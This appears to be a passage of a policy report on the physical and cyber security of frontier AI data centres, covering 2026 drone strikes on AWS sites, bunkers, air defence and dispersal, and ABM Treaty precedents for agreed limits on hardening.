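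Albright and colleagues note that if Natanz was the target, whoever wrote Stuxnet must have known things the IAEA did not. Inspectors can therefore tell a rival whether a project is dangerous without revealing how to sabotage it. That makes inspection easier for the owner to accept, but it doesn't restore the milder options that strong security takes away.

AI is also harder to inspect than enrichment, because the same chips can do harmless or dangerous work. Barnett and Scher mention the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly over each other's territory to check on military activity, but aerial photographs don't show what the computers inside a building are doing. They also say that if a dangerous advance took only a little extra training of an existing model, other countries might get almost no warning. Inspectors would need nearly continuous access.

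Attestation, a chip's signed record of its own software, might provide this. The records are small enough to fit within a strict limit on outbound data, and they don't contain the weights. However, the state under inspection owns the machines and can open them at any time. With far more money and time than went into *TEE.fail*, it could probably forge the records too. Inspectors would need to bring hardware they trusted or find a way to ensure that nobody had tampered with the chips.

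The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months. If a company did so that quickly, foreign spies might lose their access long before governments had negotiated an inspection agreement. For inspections to replace spying without a dangerous gap, governments will have to start work on them well before laboratories make the switch.

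## Bunkers, blast protection, air defence and dispersal

If computer security means a rival can attack an AI site only with missiles and drones, the site's owner may want to protect the building too. The owner can bury the site, strengthen it, defend the air above it or spread the work over several places. The best evidence on what these weapons do to a data centre comes from the war that began in February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran.

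### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iran retaliated by firing drones and missiles at Gulf states that host American forces. In early March its drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged that too. The company reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). According to DroneXL (2026), the strikes also damaged cooling systems, and engineers had to wait for local authorities to approve restoring power.

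On 2 March AWS expected recovery to take "at least a day". By the end of April it expected several months, and 37 of its services in the UAE were still disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In September AWS gave up on recovering any data that customers kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). More than seven months after the first strikes, Amazon still had no date for restoring full service in either country.

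Bahrain's outage lasted so long partly because the attacks continued. A second zone there failed in April, taking the whole Bahrain region offline. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that satellite images in July showed damage to two AWS sites in Bahrain after Iran claimed to have hit them with missiles. The UAE is a better test of what a single round of drones can do, because the later reported strikes on AWS were all in Bahrain. Even so, repairs probably take longer in a country under threat of further attack than in peacetime.

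The strikes also defeated AWS's usual protection against accidents. The company divides each region into at least three availability zones, all within 100 kilometres of each other. Each zone is a group of data centres that can take over from another zone after a fire or power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the drones knocked out two of the three UAE zones at once, so back-up plans that relied on a neighbouring zone failed. Customers with copies in another part of the world could restart there.

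None of these sites is known to have trained a frontier model. A strike might do more harm to a training site, because its chips are expensive and its work is harder to move to rented computers than a bank's website. The strikes still support MAIM's assumption that a rival can put a large data centre out of action for months without using its most powerful weapons. They also fit the earlier sorting of protections, since AWS's guards, fences, cameras and alarms, which Chan notes are there to stop intruders, could not stop a drone.

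Iranian data centres were also targets. According to Asia Society, an American-Israeli missile strike hit the digital security centre of Iran's Sepah Bank about a week after the drones struck AWS.

### What owners changed

Most AWS customers moved their work to other regions. AI Directory reports that Pure Data Centre Group, a London developer, paused all new investment in the Middle East after the war damaged one of its sites. But Microsoft announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030.

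EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects had generally continued, despite a sharp rise in insurance costs. The companies leading the Saudi and UAE AI programmes, Humain and G42, have announced plans to harden their sites, but neither has explained how.

The most detailed reporting on a redesign is about the UAE-US AI Campus, a 5-gigawatt project led by G42. It originated in a Reuters story of 11 September, which The Straits Times reprinted as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. EnterpriseAM's account comes from the same story, so it isn't independent confirmation.

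Reuters spoke to six people, who included an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives briefed on the discussions. The support for each part of the plan varies:

- Four of them said that a network of data centres across the country would probably replace the single campus of 26 square kilometres. They also said officials were considering air defences and putting some buildings underground.
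- Three said the redesign included interceptors for drones and missiles, and electronic jamming.
- Two said officials might put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains.
- One mentioned blast-resistant concrete and extra back-up power and cooling.

Reuters couldn't establish how close the plan was to final or how it would affect cost and schedule. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under continuous review. The first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt site called Stargate UAE, is going ahead at its current location, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Iran had threatened that site in an April video that included a map of its supposed location.

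The UAE is therefore considering all four kinds of hardening at once. They work against different weapons, and these grades are rough judgements:

| Measure | Small drones | Missiles | Heavy penetrating bombs | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burial | Strong | Strong, if deep enough | Depends on depth | Little |
| Blast protection | Some help to strong | Some help against a near miss | None | Little |
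| Air defence | Strong against a few | Some help | Some help, by threatening the aircraft | None |
| Dispersal | Some help | Some help | Some help | Makes it easier |

### Burial

Burying servers puts soil, rock and concrete between them and a weapon. An ordinary bomb that explodes at the surface loses much of its energy to the air, and the ground absorbs a lot of the rest. A fairly shallow bunker can stop small drones. The owner has to dig deeper or use much more concrete to stop missiles with penetrating warheads.

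In June 2025 American aircraft dropped bombs of more than 13 tonnes each on Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant deep inside a mountain. The head of the IAEA said he expected very significant damage. Estimates of how far the wider American attack set back Iran's nuclear programme ranged from months to years.

Very few states can deliver such bombs, and a heavy bomber has to get close to the target to drop one. A deep bunker in a country with good air defences could therefore be very hard to destroy without nuclear weapons.

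Stopping the work in an underground data centre may be easier than destroying the site. A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so a 1-gigawatt site has to get rid of about a gigawatt of heat. The power lines and the equipment that releases the heat have to reach the surface somewhere. An attacker who hit those could halt the project until replacements arrived. The chips and weights would survive, so the owner would lose months but not the whole investment.

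The published cost estimates come from people with something to gain. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) quotes Larry Hall, the owner of Survival Condo, a Kansas company that sells bunkers. He estimates that a new underground data centre hardened against nuclear attack would cost more than $2,000 a square foot in the United States, twice as much as building above ground. At that price, the shelter for an average data centre might cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers. The least expensive bunker his firm has priced was an existing one of 54,000 square feet for $45 million, or about $830 a square foot.

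On time, Hall disagrees with the authors of the 2025 MAIM paper:

| | Hall | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build underground | More than three years | Three to five times as long as above ground |
| Ratio to building above ground | At least one to two times | Three to five times |
| In years, if a surface site takes 1.5 to 3 | More than 3 | 4.5 to 15 |
| What suits their case | Burial is practical | Burial is impractical |

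The two estimates can overlap, since "more than three years" has no upper limit, but they describe different projects. Most of Hall's clients want something smaller than a city block, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned with the enormous sites that train frontier models. Hall's figures are probably a decent guide to a bunker for storing weights or running a finished model. The longer estimate seems more plausible for a gigawatt of training capacity, but nobody has built a site that size underground and published the cost.

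Money may be the smaller obstacle. If a 1-gigawatt campus has 4 million square feet of floor space, an extra $1,000 a square foot comes to $4 billion, about 13% of Stargate UAE's planned cost. Underground cooling and power would add to that, but a government that believed its survival was at stake would probably pay.

A delay of several years is worse, because a lead in AI can disappear within a year. A company that waited for its bunker could lose the race before construction finished. It could train at exposed sites in the meantime, as the UAE apparently plans to do with its first phase. But rivals can see a very large excavation from space, and any who planned to attack would have a reason to do so before the owner moved in.

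Building underground helps a little against theft. A bunker has few entrances to guard, and the ground weakens stray radio signals, which makes eavesdropping harder. The sealed room and shielded racks in the draft SL5 standard provide most of the same benefit and cost far less. But a hacker or a bribed employee can take the weights from a bunker the same way as from an office block.

### Blast protection

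An owner who doesn't want to build underground can strengthen a surface building. Steel bars inside concrete help a wall bend without falling apart. Panels around the servers can stop flying fragments, and solid walls between server halls can confine an explosion or fire to one hall.

These measures help most against a near miss, such as the first strike on AWS in Bahrain, where stronger walls might well have reduced the damage. They would have helped less in the UAE, where the drones hit the buildings directly. Much also depends on what happens after the explosion, since AWS lost power and its own fire suppression caused water damage. An owner who installed blast panels but kept a single power feed and sprinkler system could still lose the whole site to a small drone.

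Blast protection is fairly cheap. Fattah and colleagues cite an estimate from Integrated Security Systems that features such as perimeter walls or protection for servers could add about 5% to 7% to the cost of a data centre. The firm sells blast-proof panels, so it has an incentive to make them sound affordable. It is also unclear which costs the percentage applies to. Blast protection would add $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion if the percentage applied to all of Stargate UAE's $30 billion, but much less if it applied only to the buildings and not the chips inside them.

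Some of this protection is already common. John Bekisz of Guidepost, a security consultancy, told Jones that missiles had "not been the top priority" for data centres but that owners had long worried about car bombs and smuggled explosives. Many sites therefore have blast-proof windows, as well as the reinforced doors and vehicle barriers that also slow intruders. Designers can include thicker walls in a new building without much delay, but Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, warned that adding protection to existing large data centres would take significant time and effort.

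Thicker walls slow down a thief with cutting tools, and panels around the servers might delay an armed raider. Neither protects against theft over the network. Owners who fear terrorists or a few cheap drones gain the most. A major power with accurate missiles could still destroy a strengthened building, so these measures do relatively little to weaken the kind of deterrence that MAIM describes.

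### Air defence

Air defence is meant to stop a weapon before it reaches the building. The cheapest form is a net above or beside the building to catch drones. Jamming costs more and interferes with the radio signals a drone uses to navigate or receive orders, so it works poorly against drones that steer by camera or by their own motion sensors. Neither nets nor jamming do much against a fast missile.

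Interceptors can destroy an incoming weapon before it hits. A radar tracks the weapon, a computer predicts its path, and the system fires a small missile at it. Israel's Iron Dome is the best-known example. EnterpriseAM puts interceptors and burial among the more expensive options but gives no prices. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, told the publication that hardening makes the economics of Gulf data centres look "much more challenging". The costs support his case against American companies building there, which he was already making before the war.

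The main difficulty is that a data centre is large and can't move, while the attacker chooses how much to send. Suppose the defences stop 90% of incoming drones and each drone's fate is independent of the others:

- If the attacker sends 5 drones, the chance that at least one gets through is 41%.
- If it sends 20, the chance is 88%.

One drone may be enough to do serious damage. The defender may also run out of interceptors, which often cost far more than the drones they destroy. Air defence can therefore make an attack harder, but it is less effective at preventing a determined one.

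A company can put up nets itself, but it needs the government for most other air defences. American law generally forbids private companies to jam radio signals or shoot down aircraft, including drones. Gulf governments already defend refineries and desalination plants from missiles. Jesse Marks, whom Jones cites, says the important question is whether they will extend that protection to data centres or treat them as ordinary commercial property. Extending it might be quick where air-defence batteries are already nearby. Elsewhere, a data centre's owner has to compete with cities and air bases for scarce equipment.

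Being near a military base also has disadvantages. Two people confirmed to Reuters that Stargate UAE is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted during the war. The base's defences may help protect the site, but the base is also one of the most obvious targets in the country.

Air defence adds almost nothing against theft. A radar might spot a spy's small drone trying to pick up wireless signals, but a shielded room already blocks those signals. Air defence also puts the soldiers who run it near the site, so the owner has to make sure they can't get inside.

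Nets and jammers protect mainly against terrorists and weaker states, so a treaty might treat them more leniently than interceptors. A large interceptor system also protects against major powers. It covers whatever else is nearby too, which gives the host government a reason to share the cost.

### Dispersal

Dispersal makes each site less important. If an owner splits 5 gigawatts equally among ten sites, an attacker who destroys one removes a tenth of the computing power. To stop the project, the attacker has to find and hit most of the others.

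Dispersed sites need to be far apart. Amazon's zones were far enough apart to keep one fire from disabling them all, but too close together to offer the same protection in a war. The UAE's proposed network has the same limitation, because the whole country is within range of Iranian missiles. The network would force Iran to use more weapons and prevent a single strike from disabling all of it, but a long campaign could still reach every site.

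The cost of dispersal depends on what the owner spreads out. Copying data is cheap, and Kantarcioglu recommends it as the least expensive protection but advises paying extra to keep copies in a different region. Running a finished model at several sites isn't very hard, because each site can answer queries on its own.

Training one model across several sites is much harder, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Rochefort (2026), in *Guerre en Iran*, notes that large training runs need their chips close together, so dispersal makes them slower and more expensive. As a rough example, suppose two sites train a model together and each has to send the other 2 terabytes of updates after every step. A link that carries 400 gigabits a second would need 40 seconds each time. If the calculation takes 20 seconds, the chips spend most of their time waiting. Faster links or exchanging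 updates less often can reduce the wait, but the owner has to pay for the links or change how it trains.

ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026) describes a plan by two American firms to combine dispersal with burial by putting small AI data centres underground for the US military. Traysar has a truck-mounted drilling platform, and Armada makes modular data centres. They want to connect the buried sites so that no critical job depends on any one of them.

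Both firms would profit from the idea, which is still at an early stage. Armada's largest module uses 10 megawatts, so matching Stargate UAE would take 100 of them. Such a network might suit an army that wants to keep running trained models during a war, but it looks far less suitable for training the next frontier model.

Keeping spare parts is a simpler way to recover from an attack, and EnterpriseAM lists it as another option for Gulf owners. Spares don't reduce the damage, but they could shorten an outage considerably if owners would otherwise wait a long time for a transformer. Unlike spare copies of the weights, they have no obvious effect on theft.

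### Many copies or one target

Each site that runs a model needs its weights. A thief has to succeed at only one site, whereas an attacker who wants to wipe out the model has to destroy every copy. Suppose that each site has a 2% chance of losing its copy to a thief in a given year, and that a strike on a site destroys the copy there 90% of the time. If the sites are equal in size and all these chances are independent:

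| | 1 site | 3 sites | 10 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief gets at least one copy during the year | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| Strikes on every site destroy every copy | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| Share of computing power lost if one site goes | 100% | 33% | 10% |

Moving from one site to ten makes the model much more likely to survive but makes theft about nine times as likely. In practice the sites wouldn't be independent, because they would probably run the same software and one flaw could open all of them. The company would also need ten times as many guards and custodians, and the tenth site might be less secure than the first if the best staff don't want to live there.

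For this reason RAND wants few copies of the weights. The draft SL5 standard also confines each weight enclave to a single building and allows no direct link between enclaves. Couriers can't carry encrypted drives between enclaves after every training step, so an SL5 laboratory would have to do each large training run in one place.

Limits on outbound data also conflict with splitting training across sites. RAND's SL4 limit for a 2-terabyte model is about 100 gigabytes a year, but each of the two sites in the training example would have to send 20 times that much after a single step. The company could avoid the limit by treating both sites and the cable between them as one protected system, if it could secure such a long link against the most capable states.

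A company that protects its weights very well may give rivals a more concentrated target. Supporters of MAIM would probably welcome this. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse its AI infrastructure as well as harden it, which would mean accepting either weaker protection against theft or slower training.

The conflict is less severe for the weights alone than for the whole project. An owner can store an encrypted copy far from the main site and keep the key elsewhere. It might divide the key into five parts and give them to five people in different cities, with any three enough to rebuild it. A thief who took the stored copy could not read it, and the owner could lose two of the five parts in an attack without losing the model. This conflicts with RAND's rule against back-ups for lost keys at SL5, because anyone who could persuade or coerce three of the five people could unlock the weights.

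A stored copy doesn't replace the computers, however. An owner whose only large site is destroyed must find tens of thousands of chips before it can train again, and any site it borrows may not meet the same security rules. It therefore has a strong reason to protect the main site from attack, and keeping everything in one place makes that cheaper, with only one site to bury or surround with interceptors. Strict theft protection could lead a company to build the bunkers that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to forgo.

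## Where an agreed dividing line could fall

A company that keeps its weights at one well-guarded site has a strong reason to fortify that site. If rivals want the site to stay open to attack, governments will have to agree on which protections owners may build. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar bargain in 1972, when each promised to leave most of its territory open to the other's nuclear missiles.

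### How the 1972 treaty limited defences

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, usually called the ABM Treaty, in Moscow in May 1972. *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, a US Congressional Research Service briefing last updated in April 2000, explains the reasoning behind it. Many officials believed that neither side would limit its offensive missiles if the other built widespread defences, because it would want more missiles to get through them. The two governments therefore agreed to limit defences and freeze the number of missile launchers at the same time.

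The treaty didn't ban missile defence altogether. It banned any defence of the whole country and put strict limits on what remained:

- Each country could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. A protocol in 1974 cut this to one.
- An area could have a radius of up to 150 kilometres, with no more than 100 interceptors and 100 launchers.
- Neither country could base missile defences at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles.
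- Neither could build launchers that fired several interceptors at once or reloaded quickly.

A cap on the number of interceptors is useful because the other side doesn't need to know how good they are. If each interceptor can destroy only one warhead, 100 perfect interceptors can't stop 101 warheads, and both countries had far more than that.

To check compliance, each country relied on its own "national technical means", chiefly satellites. Neither could interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal activities from them. But the ban on concealment didn't require either country to change its existing construction practices, so factories could keep their roofs.

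An AI agreement would need a similar exception. The draft SL5 standard calls for sealed and shielded rooms, which a total ban on concealment would forbid. A narrower ban could let a laboratory hide what its staff and computers do, but not how deep the building goes or how thick its roof is.

The treaty also restricted radars that warn of a missile attack, since a powerful one could help guide interceptors. New ones had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Five years later the Americans were still trying to get rid of it, according to their instructions for the treaty's third review, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*. The radar was easy to find because it was so large, but Moscow didn't admit the violation until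 1989, six years after it was spotted.

Either country could leave the treaty with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Six months was too short to build a national missile defence, and it is too short to build a large underground data centre. But it is plenty of time to drive air-defence launchers to an existing site, and an intelligence recursion might change a great deal in that time.

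### Air defences that might stop missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of surface-to-air missiles for shooting down aircraft. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed these, but a good enough air-defence missile might also hit a nuclear warhead. Article VI therefore barred both sides from giving non-ABM weapons or radars the ability to counter strategic missiles, and from testing them "in an ABM mode".

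The treaty didn't define that phrase. The American delegation gave its own reading in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). It would object if, for example, the Soviet Union tested an interceptor against a target that flew like a strategic missile, or at an altitude too high for defence against aircraft. In 1978 the two sides agreed on a definition, which was still classified when the Congressional Research Service wrote about it.

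American officials also had a rule of thumb called the Foster Box, named after the Pentagon's research chief. They reviewed a test more closely if it involved a target faster than 2 kilometres a second or an interception above 40 kilometres. Exceeding either limit didn't automatically count as a violation.

The United States has objected to air defences around particular buildings before. In 1970 it announced that it would regard any additional surface-to-air missiles around the Soviet Hen House warning radars as inconsistent with an agreement. The Soviet Union never accepted this, so the example shows only that one superpower thought such a limit worth seeking.

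### The 1997 demarcation agreements

By the early 1990s the Americans wanted better defences against theatre missiles, which have shorter ranges than strategic ones. Iraq had fired dozens of theatre missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia during the Gulf War. The treaty allowed defences against them but did not define exactly how theatre missiles differed from strategic ones.

In 1972, the shortest-range weapon that both sides treated as strategic was a Soviet submarine missile that could fly 1,400 kilometres. Two decades later, that missile was out of service and China had a theatre missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres. A limit based on the Soviet missile would have restricted defences against the Chinese one.

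The negotiators also disagreed about what to measure. The Americans proposed counting an interceptor as a missile defence only if it had demonstrated that it could hit a target moving faster than 5 kilometres a second. Russia worried that American interceptors might have capabilities that tests had not shown. It proposed a speed limit of 3 kilometres a second for both the target and the interceptor.

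They settled on two agreements, the *First Agreed Statement* (1997) and the *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) of the Standing Consultative Commission, which the ABM Treaty had created to handle disputes.

| | Interceptors up to 3 km a second | Faster interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest permitted test target | 5 km a second | 5 km a second |
| Longest permitted range of test target | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
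| Based in space | Not possible, since any space-based interceptor counted as faster | Forbidden |
| Who decided whether a system complied | The agreement itself, if tests stayed within the limits | Each country, for its own systems |

The target limit had a physical basis, because China's missile reached about 5 kilometres a second and modern strategic missiles at least 7. The interceptor limit was more political. The US Army's most advanced theatre interceptor flew at about 2.8 kilometres a second, just under the limit, while the Navy's options were well over it, and the Americans got a looser rule for those. In a joint statement at Helsinki, published in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997), the two presidents added that neither side planned land- or air-based interceptors faster than 5.5 kilometres a second, or sea-based ones faster than 4.5. Either side could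 change these plans.

The agreements never took effect. President Clinton didn't send them to the Senate, where many Republicans thought the whole ABM Treaty was out of date. His successor, George W. Bush, gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002.

Bush's main reason for withdrawing from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was the threat from terrorists and smaller hostile states, not from Russia. AI sites have the same problem, because a defense meant for one attacker can also work against another. An American company in the Gulf might want a stronger roof because of Iran, but China could see it as protection against Chinese strikes.

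### A line by type of protection

The simplest rule would let owners protect their data and vet their staff however they liked, but forbid them to harden their buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues propose formal understandings against fortifying data centres, and they think even rumours of fortification could unsettle rivals. The freedom to choose every other protection is inferred from their argument. They might not accept it in full, because they also think security against superpowers would raise the risk of escalation.

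The rule would allow encryption, air gaps, vetting, guards and shielded rooms, but forbid burial, blast walls and air defence. Dispersal is also a form of hardening, but a ban on it would be unworkable because companies open new data centres for ordinary commercial reasons. Vehicle barriers and blast-proof windows, which many data centres already have, would need exceptions.

Verification would be easier than for most rules about AI. Satellites can detect a large excavation, a radar or a missile launcher. Inspectors could check the roof and walls after the concrete is finished but before the computers arrive, when the building contains no secrets to steal. They could return after a renovation and stay outside the server halls. None of these checks would need the AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest for examining code on site and reporting only whether it complies.

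A state could evade the ban by moving chips into an old mine or military bunker without any new digging. It could also build a data centre beside an air base and share the base's defences, or build one in another country. The ABM Treaty closed a similar loophole by forbidding both sides to deploy missile defences abroad or transfer them to other countries. An AI agreement would need the same kind of clause, since American companies are already building large sites in the Gulf.

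The bigger problem is that the ban covers too much. It would stop a data centre's owner from putting up a net against a drone that costs a tiny fraction as much as the data centre. After the strikes on Amazon's sites, a Gulf government seems very unlikely to agree to that.

### Measured limits

A second approach would allow hardening up to a fixed limit. This is an inference from the numerical limits in the ABM Treaty and the 1997 agreements. Hendrycks and Khoja ask states to avoid hardening that others could see as a "drastic escalation", which suggests that they could tolerate milder hardening, but they don't propose a number.

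Suppose that an agreement allowed the following (the figures are invented to show how it would work):

- up to 1 metre of concrete or earth above the computers
- doors and walls rated for a car bomb at the fence, but nothing stronger
- up to 20 interceptors within 50 kilometres of the site.

A reinforced roof and a few drone interceptors would be legal. A deep bunker or a large missile-defence battery would not.

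Inspectors could check depth, blast strength and the number of launchers without access to the computers. They could measure the depth with ordinary surveying equipment. Blast strength is harder to check because a finished wall hides the steel inside it, so they would have to come before the builders poured the concrete or drill out a small sample later. They could count launchers in satellite images, though small ones are easy to hide in a shed.

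The limit on interceptors is a problem because interceptors also protect whatever is nearby. A circle with the ABM Treaty's 150-kilometre radius covers about 70,700 square kilometres, nearly the size of the United Arab Emirates. Even a 50-kilometre radius can take in a city and an air base. Stargate UAE, which is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, would probably break the rule as soon as the rule took effect. Governments could avoid this by requiring companies to build new AI sites away from existing defences. This would fit with Hendrycks and colleagues' recommendation to put data centres far from cities, but it wouldn't help with sites that already exist.

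The same depth limit also wouldn't leave both sides equally exposed. A depth within reach of the bombs that American aircraft dropped on Fordow might be beyond the reach of China's non-nuclear missiles. China would therefore want a shallower limit than the United States would, and each government would have technical arguments for the figure that suited its own weapons. The United States and Russia spent about four years on this sort of argument before 1997.

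The easiest way to cheat is to stay under the limit while preparing to exceed it. An owner could pile earth onto a roof fairly quickly, but only if the roof was strong enough. Three metres of soil weighs about five tonnes per square metre, far more than an ordinary roof can carry. A good agreement would therefore limit the load a roof can bear as well as what is on it.

Mobile interceptors are harder to deal with because a state could keep them 51 kilometres away and move them closer in an afternoon. The ABM Treaty banned missile defences on vehicles, but many of today's best air defences travel on trucks, and no major power is likely to give them up for an AI agreement.

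Hendrycks and Khoja defend vague red lines for AI projects, noting that courts manage well with words like "reasonable", while tax law is precise and fragile. A depth limit would encourage owners to build right up to it, but a vague ban on "excessive" hardening would leave satellite analysts with nothing to measure. The Foster Box offers a compromise in which the owner of a roof thicker than a metre would have to explain it and admit inspectors, but would not automatically be in violation.

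### A line by adversary

Governments could instead draw the line according to whom a defence is meant to stop. Owners could protect their sites against thieves, terrorists and small drones, but not against another state's missiles. This is an inference too, though the 1997 agreements are a close precedent. They let each side build defences against theatre missiles from other countries, on the principle that neither would deploy them against the other. The scale of these defences was also supposed to match the theatre missiles each country faced.

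All protections against theft would be legal, as would guards, vehicle barriers, drone nets and jammers. Deep bunkers would be illegal, and so would interceptors that can stop cruise or ballistic missiles. Whether a reinforced roof was legal would depend on which weapons it was designed to withstand. That test is awkward because a roof built to withstand one weapon also gives some protection against others.

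This rule is politically much easier than a ban on all hardening, because a government wouldn't have to explain why a $30 billion data centre must stay defenceless against an amateur with a drone. It would also help keep weights away from terrorists, which supporters of MAIM want anyway.

However, it isn't always clear which weapons belong to which adversary. Iran, a state, used drones to put Amazon's data centres out of action. If owners are allowed to defend against drones, a rival loses one of its cheaper options and has to start with missiles. If they aren't, the rule hardly differs from a complete ban.

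The negotiators would have to define the forbidden defences by the targets they can hit, and target speed might again serve as the dividing line. A long-range propeller drone like those Iran makes flies at about 50 metres a second, and a typical cruise missile at about 240, nearly five times as fast. In 1997 the strategic missiles were only about 1.4 times as fast as the theatre ones. An agreement might let owners use only defences tested against targets slower than 100 metres a second. But jet-powered drones already fly faster than that, so the gap between drones and cruise missiles is narrowing, just as theatre missiles came to exceed the 1,400-kilometre threshold.

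Rivals could verify each other's air defences almost entirely at test ranges, far from any AI laboratory. In 1995, the United States and Russia agreed on advance notice of theatre-defence tests, visits to each other's ranges, exchanges of data and yearly reports on where the systems were routinely deployed. Similar measures could teach a rival a lot about drone interceptors without revealing anything about AI, though inspectors would still need to check the laboratory's roof.

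A party could cheat by building a system that can do more than its tests showed, as Russia feared in the 1990s. A software update or data from a distant radar might let a drone interceptor hit faster targets. The risk is smaller for very small interceptors, since a slow one with a short range can't do much against a ballistic missile. Russia's proposal to cap the speed of the interceptor as well as the target would therefore be worth reviving. Owners protecting a site from propeller drones would lose little by accepting it.

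### Exposed power and cooling

An agreement could also leave the building unrestricted and require its power and cooling to stay vulnerable to attack. This is an inference from MAIM's escalation ladder, which includes attacks on both. The owner could put the computers at any depth underground, but would have to leave the substations and the equipment that releases heat above ground, without blast walls or air defences, and limit its back-up power.

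This rule is hard to evade at a large site because the site's energy supply and waste heat are hard to hide. A 1-gigawatt data centre running on diesel generators would burn about 6 million litres of fuel a day, or roughly 200 tanker lorries' worth. If the owner tried to absorb the heat in a hidden reservoir, one day's heat would warm about 690,000 cubic metres of water by 30 degrees. A month's heat would require more than 20 million cubic metres, equal to a cube of water about 275 metres high.

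Infrared satellites can detect warm cooling equipment, and ordinary ones can photograph power lines and fuel tanks, so inspectors would rarely need to go inside. A rival could estimate the site's electricity use and therefore its computing power, but satellites already reveal much of this.

A 10-megawatt site needs only a hundredth as much fuel and water as a 1-gigawatt site, so its owner could hide a month's supply much more easily. A site that small couldn't train a frontier model in a reasonable time, but it could store weights or run a finished model for a modest number of users. A coastal site might also send its heat into the sea through buried pipes, though inspectors could look for the outlets.

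The most practical way to evade such an agreement is to buy spare parts. An owner with a warehouse of transformers and pumps could leave the power and cooling completely exposed, and an attack may still stop work for only a couple of weeks. Governments could limit spares, but that would also slow repairs after a storm.

The rule would expose the site to attack by anyone, not only by rival states. Harris and Harris claim that a small team could disable a data centre cheaply, and this agreement would require the owner to leave some weak points unprotected. Guards and fences could still keep people away, but they wouldn't stop drones, which terrorists also have. The site would also need its own power supply, so that an attack on it didn't black out a city.

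This approach could preserve a milder option than missiles if hackers could reach the power and cooling controls, but then criminals could reach them too. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention "joint off-switches", which might serve the same purpose more safely, but they don't explain how one would work. Presumably two governments could each shut down certain AI projects without bombing anything. A project's owner would have to trust its rival not to use the switch in a trade dispute, and both would have to keep everyone else away from it.

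### One site under all four lines

A hypothetical 1-gigawatt AI site sits in a desert, far from any city or air base. It has shielded server halls, armed guards and an air gap. The roof is 80 centimetres of reinforced concrete. Nets and jammers protect the whole site from drones, including the substation and the cooling equipment. The site also has 12 small interceptors, which their manufacturer has tested only against propeller drones. The results below use the invented limits from earlier.

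| | By type | Measured limits | By adversary | Exposed power and cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shielding, guards and air gap | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reinforced roof | Forbidden | Allowed | Arguable | Allowed |
| Drone defences | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden around power and cooling |
| What the owner must change | Replace the roof, remove the drone defences | Nothing | Perhaps nothing, if it can justify the roof | Leave the substation and cooling undefended |

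A major power with accurate missiles could already disable this site. Drawing the line by type of security measure would make the owner remove its protection against terrorists and weaker states while adding very little to a superpower's ability to attack, so it would be a poor choice even for a supporter of MAIM.

The limits by type and by measurement would both forbid the owner from putting the computers 30 metres underground. The line by adversary would also forbid it, since no terrorist group has a weapon that takes 30 metres of rock to stop. The fourth rule would still allow it, on the theory that a rival could stop the work by hitting the equipment on the surface.

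Measured limits and the line based on the adversary seem the most promising, and they suit different protections. A depth limit works well for concrete and earth, because inspectors can measure them but can only guess their purpose. Limits on test targets work better for air defences, because their size is a poor guide to what they can hit. An agreement could use both, and add the rule on power and cooling for the largest sites in case someone finds a way around the depth limit.

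None of the four lines covers air gaps, which keep out saboteurs and spies as well as thieves. Governments could ban air gaps at AI laboratories, but that would help thieves, and an inspector would struggle to tell from outside whether a laboratory was complying. An agreement on buildings would therefore need a separate arrangement for inspecting the AI work itself.

### What governments have discussed

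The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but the public accounts of their talks contain nothing about limits on hardening. Officials may have raised the subject in private.

A spokesman for China's commerce ministry said in September 2026 that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The two versions of the announcement, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for it. The White House promised another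 exchange by November, and China said it would take place in November.

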